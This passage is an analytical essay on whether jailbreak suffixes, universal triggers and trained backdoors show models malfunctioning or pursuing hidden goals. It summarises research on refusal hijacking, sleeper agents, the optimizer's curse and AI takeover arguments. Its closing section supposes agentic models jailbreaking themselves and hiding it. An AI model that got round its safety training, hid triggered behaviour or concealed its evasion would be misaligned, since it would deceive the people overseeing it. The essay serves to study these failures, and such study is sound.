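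They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took what attention delivered to the template tokens in a successful attack and copied it into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Much of the suffix's effect therefore occurs at those few tokens.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes there, they used a dominance score:

*D* = (*y*ₛ · *y*) / ‖*y*‖²,

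where *y* is everything that attention delivers to the last template token at one layer, and *y*ₛ is the part that comes from the suffix. The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. Adversarial suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including readable orders to cooperate. In one example, a request for bomb-making instructions began to lose influence after about the seventh layer, and in some later layers nearly everything came from the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

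Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to hijack more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. The same pattern appeared among attempts that the model refused, so it can't simply be a consequence of success. Weakening the strongest 1% of connections from the user's message to the template tokens reduced attack success from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while lowering general performance by at most about two percentage points.

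This is good evidence that the step from recognizing harm to refusing is blocked. The request's influence weakens at the tokens where the model forms its decision, so the model's internal representation of the harm may have little effect there. The model can still attend to the request as it generates each token of its reply, which would explain how it can write a tutorial that fits the request even when the request apparently had little influence on its decision.

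Ben-Tov and colleagues measured hijacking, or how much the suffix contributes, but left the content of that contribution for later work. It could be noise that drowns out the request or a message that the model can read.

### What predicts whether a suffix will work elsewhere

If a suffix carried a message about a particular request, it should work best on similar requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Similarity between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

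A better predictor was what they call suffix push, meaning how far the suffix moves activity away from the refusal direction *r*:

push = (*a* · *r*) − (*a*ₛ · *r*),

where *a* is the model's activity without the suffix and *a*ₛ its activity with it. They combined this with how strongly the request alone activated *r*, and with how far the suffix moved activity in other directions. For Qwen-2.5-3B, with the other factors at their average values, one standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by about 21. For Llama-3.2-1B the figure was about 3. Movement in other directions mattered less, and it helped on two models but hurt on the other two.

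Such suffixes therefore seem to be general tools against refusal, as the malfunction reading predicts. However, the link between push and success doesn't establish that the push causes compliance, since the push could equally be an early sign of it. Mishra and colleagues found that activity just before the reply follows the model's own decision, so a suffix that has persuaded a model to comply will almost automatically show a large push.

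There is less evidence on transfer from one model to another. Suffixes made for Llama-3.2-1B often worked on Qwen, and push again predicted which ones did. So few suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama-3.2-1B that Ball and colleagues found no significant predictor.

### Features that sound like goals

Refusal is only one direction, and a suffix might change directions more closely related to goals. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, looked for changes along 1,036 directions. Each direction stands for a pair of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as pursuing a goal honestly versus exploiting the reward system. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about one side and 1,000 about the other. The direction is the difference between the average activity the two sets of stories produce.

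The team added optimized suffixes to harmful requests and measured activity at the last token before the reply. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the largest shifts were towards features with names such as "harmful-content generation", "secret disclosure", "proxy objectives" and "preference-model gaming". In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher.

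Someone who favours the value reading could take this as evidence that the suffix changes what the model pursues, because "proxy objectives" sounds like a change of goal and the shift comes before the model writes anything. Steering the models in the opposite direction also made the attacks less harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful the replies were, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.527 without steering and 0.079 with it, while the average for Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.340 to 0.201. Steering in random directions lowered the scores only to 0.377 and 0.332, so about a third of the effect on Qwen could be general disruption, but hardly any of the effect on Llama. Steering did not make the models refuse harmless requests more often.

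The names are weaker evidence than they seem. A model about to write harmful content is probably in a state like the one it enters when reading stories about such content, whether or not it has harmful values. The researchers also chose all 1,036 pairs in advance, so every shift had to be described by one of their labels, even if it represented something they hadn't thought of.

Overlap between directions, the source of interference in image classifiers, makes this worse. Suppose a suffix only moves activity 10 units away from refusal. The reading along a "proxy objectives" direction whose cosine with that movement is 0.3 would shift by 3, even though the suffix had changed nothing about the model's objectives. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a strong reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction.

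Even an accurate reading of the model's active features would not show that it has a goal. Almost anyone who reads a novel about a murderer will think about murder, which doesn't mean they intend to commit one. To show that a suffix gave the model a goal, researchers would need evidence that the active feature makes the model choose means to an end, and choose different means when the first ones fail. The steering results show only that the features affect how harmful a reply is.

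The experiments on attention, transfer and concept directions are also limited by model size, since the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Leading models are thought to be much larger, and many reason at length before replying, which gives an internal record that the request is harmful more chances to affect the answer.

### Whether the model can read the nonsense

Some strings that look like nonsense to people have meaning for models. In 2025 Duan and colleagues used a search to turn ordinary sentences into strings that people could not understand but whose meaning models could recover. Models could answer questions about passages rewritten this way, including models that had not been used in the search. Models trained on rewritten instructions won 49.7% of comparisons with models trained on the originals, so the rewriting had lost almost nothing useful. The models seemed to ignore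 the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words.

This shows that unreadable text can carry a message, but that search was designed to preserve one. The search for an adversarial suffix selects only for the model's agreement. A suffix might produce agreement by conveying a message like "begin by agreeing", as one of Zou and colleagues' suffixes nearly did, or without conveying any message.

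Other experiments suggest that some suffixes act like instructions about style. Adding the same suffix to different requests can give the replies a shared characteristic. Researchers have also extracted features from harmless data and turned them into suffixes. Some of these suffixes also got models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. A strong enough tendency towards a certain kind of answer may outweigh the tendency to refuse.

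If so, the nonsense has a meaning, but not one that would excuse the model. The nurse wrongly believed that the bottle contained medicine, but a suffix that amounts to an instruction about style doesn't give the model a false belief about the request. It also doesn't reveal a hidden wish to do harm, since the model would be following an instruction unrelated to harm.

The direct test would be to translate a suffix into plain English and see whether the translation has the same effect. If "this request is for a film script" worked as well as the suffix and lowered the harm signal in the same way, that would be good evidence of a mistaken belief. If a translation such as "nobody is monitoring this conversation" worked, that would strongly support an explanation based on the model's values. If no translation worked, the suffix probably doesn't affect the model the way language does.

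### Whether the persona shifts

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues described how to measure a model's distance from its default character. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity for each one. The activity varied mainly with how much the character resembled the ordinary helpful assistant. The team called this direction of variation the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to take on other identities, and sometimes made it speak in a mystical, theatrical way.

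Models also drifted along the axis without anyone steering them. They stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions about the nature of AI. Limiting how far the model's internal activity could move along the axis roughly halved harmful replies to jailbreaks that assigned the model a character.

This work covers conversations and role-play, not nonsense suffixes. It shows that persona shifts can cause failures, but not that they cause case A. The limited evidence mildly suggests that they don't. In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction did not seem to change a model's personality in conversation, so refusal can fail while the default character stays in place. Lu and colleagues' method could settle this fairly easily by comparing a model's position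 on the axis after a plain request, the same request with random tokens, and the same request with a working suffix.

### Cut brakes and the driver's wishes

A model that detects that a request is harmful and helps anyway may still care about the harm. The adversarial input may have disabled whatever normally makes the model refuse, as cutting a car's brakes prevents a driver from stopping.

The argument makes the doubtful assumption that registering harm is like knowing about it. A smoke alarm registers smoke without knowing anything. In some models, the harm signal may mostly reflect a prompt's wording, so it could be high even if the model hasn't judged that anyone would get hurt. In some apparent cases of a model registering harm and complying, the model didn't comply. Mishra and colleagues arranged a check of 135 replies that a standard method had counted as answers to harmful requests,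 and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unusual words.

Information also has to reach where a decision is made. A pharmacist may care a great deal about patients and still not think of a dangerous drug interaction while filling a prescription, despite having read about it last year. The hijacking results suggest that something similar happens in case A, since the request has lost much of its influence by the time the model is ready to reply.

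The value reading is more plausible once the reply is under way, because the model has a chance to stop at any point in the tutorial. If it recognises the harm again as it writes, missing information can no longer explain the failure. However, in two of the three attacks that Chua and colleagues studied, the refusal signal also came back strongly during the reply, and the model still carried on. This looks more like an inability to stop than indifference to the harm. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse in their opening words, so they may never have learned to stop halfway.

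Forcing the harm signal back up doesn't reliably restore refusal either. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that write the beginning of the model's reply for it. Restoring the harm direction raised refusals by 34 percentage points more than a random change of the same size in one test, and by 17 in another, but random changes accounted for a third to a half of the total effect. Some of the attacked models wrote that the activity was illegal and then explained how to do it. The warning could mean that something in the model still opposed the harm, or it could just be a phrase that usually comes with such topics.

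One weakness of the brake analogy is that it assumes a driver whose wish to stop is separate from the brakes. In a language model, refusal might be the only thing that steers the model away from harm. If so, a suffix that disables refusal would remove the value itself for as long as the suffix is there. A low score for car theft on Gilg and colleagues' preference probe during an attack would suggest that something besides refusal still ranked it as a bad outcome.

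If a model complies with harmful requests after its refusal direction is removed, that doesn't show whether its values are good or bad, so it helps to look at how it behaves in ordinary conversation. A model that had been hiding a wish to do harm might be expected to show it there once the refusal direction was gone. Arditi and colleagues saw no sign of this in their modified models, which seemed to behave normally apart from no longer refusing. This slightly favours the view that the failure is a malfunction rather than the release of a hidden wish, but their tests were brief and weren't designed to detect unrequested harm.

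## Whether the resulting behaviour pursues a goal

An adversarial input that releases a hidden wish should lead the model to pursue a goal of its own once its refusals fail, while one that only breaks a mechanism should lead it to behave erratically or do whatever the user asked. Assessors can look for this difference even when they can't inspect a model's internal activity.

### Benign and malign failures

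In 2018 Paul Christiano divided the failures of AI systems into benign and malign ones. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation that it can't handle and behaves erratically or serves an outside attacker. In a malign failure, it stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, and Christiano compared them to security holes and human incompetence. But they don't push events in any consistent direction, whereas malign failures push them towards whatever the system pursues when it fails. Christiano thought it neither possible nor necessary to eliminate every benign failure, but hoped that developers could prevent malign ones.

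That hope rested partly on the argument that only training makes a network intelligent, so a part that never does anything during training can't be intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it would have to use parts that were active in training, under conditions that put them to a bad use. Inspectors could then study those parts on ordinary training data, without having to find the input that causes the failure. A reader objected that this assumes models can't generalise beyond their training. Christiano replied that the intelligent parts may well work in new situations, but they must have done something in training first.

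Case A easily meets this condition, because the parts of a chat model that produce clear instructions run constantly during training. Almost any fluent answer, harmless or not, meets it for the same reason, so meeting it is little evidence of a malign failure.

Christiano admitted that an innocent mistake can be hard to separate from the pursuit of an unwanted goal. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches every possible strategy for the one that the prediction ranks highest. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will tend to find strategies that exploit the error. The system will then actively pursue something the person doesn't want, even though the original error was innocent.

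Case A is hard to classify for a different reason. The model pursues the goal of the user who added the suffix, and Christiano counted serving an attacker as benign, although competently doing something the developers didn't intend sounds malign. To classify the failure, an assessor has to know where the goal came from as well as how competently the model pursues it.

### When abilities survive and the goal does not

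*2-D Robustness*, a 2019 note by Vladimir Mikulik, recast Christiano's distinction as two axes, one for how well a system's capabilities hold up in new conditions and one for how well its goal does. A system whose capabilities break will flounder, whatever its goal. If its capabilities hold up but its goal doesn't, it competently achieves the wrong thing. More robust capabilities can therefore make a system more dangerous, since a capable system with a bad goal may do more harm than a confused one.

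*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent, a program that learns by trial and error, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. The levels varied too much for the agent to memorise a route, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

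This behaviour fits at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. The team made the end wall permeable to distinguish between them. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. On the representational account of values, the critic's estimate looks like the inner state that ranks outcomes, yet the agent ran past the place that ranked highest. A system's internal scores may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour.

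More varied training largely prevents the failure. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The original agent worked properly, but its training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, and it learned to go right because that was easier.

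It is less clear that "go right" counts as a goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that ignored the screen and chose at random among moves to the right. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. A habit of pressing "right", with some skill at avoiding monsters, would explain all of this.

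Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell goals from habits. For a path τ that a system takes, they compare

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*,

with

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over fixed rules of behaviour *d*,

where η is how plausible each goal or rule seemed beforehand. If the agent hypothesis makes the path more probable, the system counts as goal-directed. The comparison is a likelihood ratio, like the one an assessor would use to weigh a single failure. The team tried it in a simple grid world. When they moved the target, a program that still went to the target's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. When they moved the starting point, a program that had memorised its moves got stuck, and its probability was about 7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in complex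 environments, so it can't yet settle what a chat model is doing.

The division into capabilities and goals can be hard to apply. Readers of Mikulik's note disagreed about an image classifier that mislabels an altered panda. One called this a failure of capability, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. Similarly, anyone who assumes that a clumsy robot plans perfectly will infer the wrong goal from its path. One participant replied that people usually have more evidence than a single piece of behaviour, and can run experiments such as changing the prompt or retraining the system.

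### Four tests

For an adversarial failure, four questions seem most useful:

1. Does the behaviour stay competent?
2. Does it persist, and adapt when something gets in the way?
3. Does it aim at the same end under different nonsense inputs?
4. Did the attacker supply that end?

If the first three answers are yes and the last is no, the model probably has a goal of its own, at least while the input is present.

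Competence alone shows very little about whether the model has a goal of its own, because it can be just as competent when carrying out someone else's. In case A, the same suffix can lead to a tutorial on hotwiring or to help with some other harmful request, depending on what the user asks for. The goal therefore almost certainly comes from the user.

In case A, a model that rewords the tutorial to get past a filter may only be serving the user diligently, since assistants also work around obstacles in harmless tasks. An assessor could learn more about persistence by having the user lose interest, say that the car has been returned and ask for a soup recipe. A model that gives the recipe was serving the user, while one that keeps steering the conversation back to car theft is guided by something other than the user's wishes.

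### How competent jailbroken models remain

Researchers have measured competence more thoroughly than the other three. Judging whether bomb-making instructions would work takes expertise, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated the tax:

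(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. One attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy very little. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones.

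Jailbreaking caused a large loss of accuracy mainly when the attack substantially changed the prompt. The simplest explanation is that these attacks made the questions harder to follow. If the model answered badly because something in it still resisted, accuracy should fall under every attack.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models, using five sets of science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. This contradicts the earlier result about larger models, perhaps because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher. Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Nonsense suffixes made with Zou and colleagues' search method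 barely reduced accuracy on any of the models.

The questions in this study were harmless, and the team measured the loss of accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak overcomes refusals. The result for suffixes therefore shows that the added nonsense doesn't confuse the model, but it is weaker evidence about how well a model thinks once its refusals have failed. The losses were also larger for questions that needed more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful carried out a task as an agent. The evidence that competence survives is weakest for long tasks, where a goal would show most clearly.

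### Why nobody thinks a Go program wants to lose

Attacks on Go programs show how a system can repeatedly fail in the same way without having that failure as a goal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat the superhuman program KataGo but lost to amateurs. One opponent took a corner of the board and led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead.

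The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. If KataGo had been pursuing a loss, it could have found another way to lose, but the restricted version played about as well as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it when neither searched ahead. To beat the restricted version, the researchers had to train a new opponent, which got KataGo to lose a large ring of stones.

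The new opponent won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. KataGo's developer later trained it on such games, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another version of the ring attack still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

KataGo therefore lost to several quite different attacks. This shared outcome doesn't show that KataGo had a goal of losing, because the researchers had rewarded every one of these opponents for winning. Searches for suffixes reward agreement in the same way, so an assessor should look for a pattern that none of the searches rewarded, such as replies that keep recommending the same company or keep discouraging the user from asking anyone else.

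### Systematic and random errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should make consistent errors, whereas one that has merely broken down may fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same tasks many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The team defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

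Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more random errors but similar accuracy, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors stayed as random or became more so, though that trend was noisy.

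The team concluded that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is some evidence for the malfunction reading of failures in general, but the experiments included no adversarial inputs, and how consistently a model fails under attack depends partly on the attack. Suppose a model should never help with car theft, and with a certain suffix it helps with probability *p*. Scoring help as 1 and refusal as 0, the average squared error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*, so half of the error is random if the suffix works half the time, but only 2% is if it works 98% of the time. Searching more effectively for a suffix makes the failure look more systematic, even though the model and its values are the same.

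Bias can also have causes other than goals. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time without wanting anything from it. For adversarial failures, measuring how much the replies vary between suffixes, in ways the searches didn't select for, would be more informative. If those differences are random, the model probably isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

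### Where the hostility in case B came from

In case B, a nonsense string draws out hostile text that no user asked for, so the hostility might seem to be the model's own. The best-known example is *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), in which Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for a six-token string that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write racist text. Of 100 samples that followed the string, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. With the same string, the figure was 58% for a model about three times larger.

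The attackers chose the hostility by searching for strings that made racist text more probable. They found that 30 short racist statements, written by hand, were enough to guide the search. The string also carried some meaning, because one of its four words named an ethnic group. That word alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples, so the rest of the string mattered. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that only 6 of the 24 possible word orders still gave coherent racist text. Replacing the named group with another redirected the abuse to the new group.

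Thirty short statements can't have supplied everything GPT-2 wrote, which included long rants with arguments of their own. That material almost certainly came from the web pages used in pretraining, though Wallace and colleagues didn't trace it. They did trace a similar attack on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Adding the word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. The team ranked the words in the training data by

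log [*p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) *p*(label))],

which is high when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest score for contradictions. The attack had found a real pattern in the data, much like the non-robust features of image classifiers. For models that answer questions about a passage, such patterns explained only part of the attacks' success.

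The question-answering attacks also suggest a simple way to check whether a goal came from the model or the attackers. One nonsense string containing "New York" made a model answer "where" questions with "New York" 46.7% of the time. When the attackers replaced "New York" with "Los Angeles" and left the rest of the string unchanged, the model answered "Los Angeles" 49.2% of the time. The model had no preference for New York, and the attackers could insert almost any answer.

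GPT-2's racist samples didn't show a consistent goal either. One opened with a slur, then became a complaint from someone tired of racist comments. A system trying to promote racism would be unlikely to argue against it halfway through, but a system that continues text on a hostile theme could easily do so, since the web contains both racist text and complaints about it. Case B shows that GPT-2 had learned to write racist text and that a short string could trigger it, but it gives little reason to think that GPT-2 was trying to achieve anything by writing it.

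### Trained triggers

In case C, somebody has trained the model to respond to a particular string. In the best-known work on this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to be helpful in most conditions but harmful when they saw a hidden cue, such as a certain year. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour could survive standard safety training. Training the models on attacks sometimes made the problem worse, because they learned to recognise the cue more precisely and so appeared safe in tests.

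A cue can also be an arbitrary string, and some developers may want a model to respond to one. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) describes training a model so that special tokens switch its safety behaviour. It presents this as an open and reversible control, unlike hidden triggers.

Training selected for the harmful behaviour, so a meaningless input doesn't by itself show that the model malfunctioned. Someone who saw only the input and the harmful reply could easily mistake case C for case A.

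The tests can help tell them apart. In case A, many different suffixes work, and what the model does depends on the request. A trained trigger should produce the same behaviour whoever types it, even if they type it by accident and want nothing harmful. The goal is then in the model's weights, because whoever trained the model put it there.

Behaviour set off by a trigger may or may not pursue a goal. A model trained to print an insult whenever it sees a certain string has only a reflex. Suppose another model hides a security flaw in a program when it sees its trigger, and hides a different flaw if a programmer removes the first. On most accounts that model has a goal, though the goal is active only when the trigger is present. The goal is no less the model's own because somebody planted it, just as people's values can be their own even if their parents taught them.

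Triggers could also arise without anyone planting them. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger imagines a model that hides a bad goal during training and waits for proof that training is over. That proof might be the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. The developers couldn't put the factors in a test because they didn't know them, but the model could check them by multiplication if they ever appeared. The factors would look like random digits to a person, but the model would take them as a sign that it was safe to misbehave. In that case, misbehaviour triggered by apparent nonsense would strongly support the value reading.

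Christiano's argument about training suggests how inspectors might detect such a model. To respond to its cue after release, the model would need a mechanism that checks for the cue, and this mechanism would probably have to run during training too, even though the cue never appeared there. A suffix found by search can work without any such check. Evidence that a model routinely tests its inputs for some rare condition would therefore suggest case C, even if nobody had found the string that meets the condition.

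## Whether the system would seek such inputs itself

People using search programs found nearly all the adversarial inputs described so far. If only attackers look for such inputs, the failures are mainly a security problem, and a model that nobody is attacking will rarely fail in these ways. But some AI safety researchers expect capable systems to look for such inputs themselves. If they are right, an adversarial input would indicate what a system will do once it can search well enough to find such inputs.

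In an online debate, one participant described an agent built from three networks. One proposes actions, another predicts their results, and a third rates those results. The agent explores many possible futures and takes the action that leads to the highest rating. It will therefore head for any strange situation that the third network greatly overrates, like the search in Christiano's example that exploits a slightly wrong prediction. Its planning finds inputs that its own ratings get wrong, much as Zou and colleagues' search found prompts that Vicuna failed to refuse.

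### Picking the top-rated plan

Suppose an agent rates each plan with some error:

score = true value + error.

Across the available plans, true value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A randomly chosen plan's score is right on average, but the top-rated plan's score is too high on average, because overrated plans are more likely to be rated highest.

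With *N* plans, the highest score averages √2 × *m*, where *m* is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the top score is error:

expected error of the top-rated plan = *m*/√2.

The expected error is about 1.1 for ten plans (*m* = 1.54) and about 3.4 for a million (*m* = 4.86). Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimizer's curse. It does little harm here, because the other half of the top score is real value, so a longer search still finds better plans. The agent could also correct its expectations by halving every score.

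The result changes if a few errors are very large. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the ratings and scores 20 despite a true value of 0. The table shows the average error and true value of the top-rated plan, with and without such flaws.

| Plans considered | Error, no flaws | True value, no flaws | Error, rare flaws | True value, rare flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
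| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 13.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

An agent that considers a thousand plans will almost never come across a worthless one that it rates far above every good plan, but an agent that considers ten million almost certainly will, and it will choose that plan. Halving the scores no longer helps, because the worthless plan still ranks first.

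Neural networks seem closer to the version with rare flaws, since image classifiers withstand random noise far better than tiny changes found by search. A search that uses gradients also doesn't have to find rare flaws by chance. However, the example only works if the agent compares all its plans on one fixed scale and always chooses the top one. Whether capable agents would plan this way is disputed.

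### An AI's favourite things

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, would probably end up with goals incompatible with our survival. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, they use human taste to explain part of the argument. Our ancestors needed nourishing food, but a taste for sugar was easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a useful proxy for nutrition when the only sweet things were foods like fruit. Technology then gave us more foods to choose from, and the ones that excite our taste buds most turned out to be unhealthy.

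Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similar proxies in AI. For example, a chatbot's training may be equally consistent with "do what makes people press thumbs-up" and "do what is good for people". The two goals diverge when the system has more options, because the thing it likes best is then less likely to be anything its developers had in mind. *Resources for Chapter 5*, which accompanies a chapter called "Its Favorite Things", adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI that could get whatever it liked best would therefore be unlikely to choose a world full of thriving people.

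The agent in the example with noisy scores makes a mistake by its own standards, since it wanted true value and didn't get it. But someone who loves ice cream doesn't love it because they have miscalculated its vitamin content. Similarly, if an AI really prefers some strange thing to human welfare, that preference isn't an error by its own standards, so careful thought about its own errors won't change its mind.

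The argument also needs only a weak assumption about planning, which is that an AI has strong preferences and its options keep growing. Food companies made many small improvements and people bought the results, without anyone ranking every possible food and picking the tastiest. But the comparison also shows that preferences don't always determine behavior, since many people know they would enjoy a diet of doughnuts and don't adopt one.

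### Values that steer the search

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, and he rejects the picture of an agent searching for whatever its values rate highest. Someone who loves candy reaches for it when it is in view, plans a trip to the shop when hungry, and perhaps salivates at the word. If they didn't salivate, or had to be a little hungrier before planning the trip, they would still love candy, so these influences don't have to match a single correct setting.

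A strange enough stimulus might excite the candy-loving parts of a person's brain more than any real candy could. In Turner's view, this doesn't show that the person's love of candy is fake or defective, and it gives the person no reason to seek out the stimulus. People who love candy want candy, not the highest possible activity in certain neurons. Turner thinks it is a confusion even to speak of maximising a value in this sense, since values guide the search for plans rather than being what the search maximises.

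Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children, one who cares only about doing things that the mother would rate as working hard, and one who cares about working hard. The first child gains from any trick that fools the mother, so her judgement would have to withstand every plan the child could think of. The second child has no reason to trick her, so her judgement can be as fallible as any parent's.

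The last step of the argument concerns agents that can think about their own thinking, such as an AI that wants to make diamonds. It could improve its methods of making them, or it could search for plans so persuasive that they would trick it into expecting diamonds that never appear. The AI can predict that the second kind of search would yield few diamonds, so its wish for diamonds leads it to choose the first and avoid inputs that would fool it. Turner accepts that such an agent will sometimes overrate a plan by accident, as people do when a bad mood affects how they judge the alternatives. But a small accidental error is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for the largest possible error.

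Turner also addresses the objection that becoming smarter means considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to become "smart" in a way that deluded it. This works only if the agent can tell in advance which ways of thinking would delude it. Turner gives the example of a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. Unless he knows this about himself and stays away from the house, his kindness elsewhere does not protect his wife there.

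Turner had no fully satisfactory program for such an agent, but sketched one that samples five changes to its current plan and accepts the first that looks like an improvement. Small steps alone don't make this safe, since Zou and colleagues' search also changed one token at a time and still ended at a suffix that defeated the model. The protection has to come from how the agent generates the proposed changes. If they reflect what it knows about making diamonds, most will be about making diamonds.

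The participant who described the agent with three networks was not convinced by this kind of reply. The agent's idea of a diamond might have a loophole that lets some easily made fake count as one. Developers can correct the fakes that turn up in training, but a new environment may make other fakes possible, and producing them will look like an excellent plan to the agent. An opponent answered that training had rewarded the agent for making diamonds but never for finding loopholes in its idea of one. The agent would therefore have strong habits of thought that lead to diamonds and no particular reason to think about fakes.

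They disagreed about what training produces. An agent has a reason to look for fakes if it is drawn to high ratings, but not if it is drawn to diamonds. Giving the agent better evidence about the object could help show which kind it is, as with the robot that fetched a shoe. If it keeps making fakes after learning that they are fakes, it was not pursuing diamonds.

Turner's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that an agent will exploit the flaws in any imperfect value it holds. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because a reflective agent protects whatever values it has, including bad ones. Turner agrees that a very capable AI that mainly valued something like paperclips would be deadly. The argument helps only if training gives the agent roughly the right values.

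### Agents that meet their own refusals

Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, applied them to chatbots. In case A, users optimize the inputs, and ChatGPT makes no effort to jailbreak itself. When asked in ordinary conversation, it even seemed to prefer not to be jailbroken. Pope's opponents could accept this, and the participant who defended the self-search argument agreed that a language model that only predicts text has no planner that would attack it. He or she also agreed that developers of such a model need to worry about adversarial inputs mainly because the public can type them.

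A reader replied to Pope that this would be different for a language model acting as an agent with a lasting goal, because its safety training would rule out some effective ways of reaching that goal. Getting round the training would therefore be useful for almost any goal. Developers who correct the agents they catch doing this may end up favouring agents that hide it. The reader found ChatGPT's stated preference against jailbreaks only mildly reassuring, because ChatGPT had nothing to gain from a jailbreak when it was asked about them.

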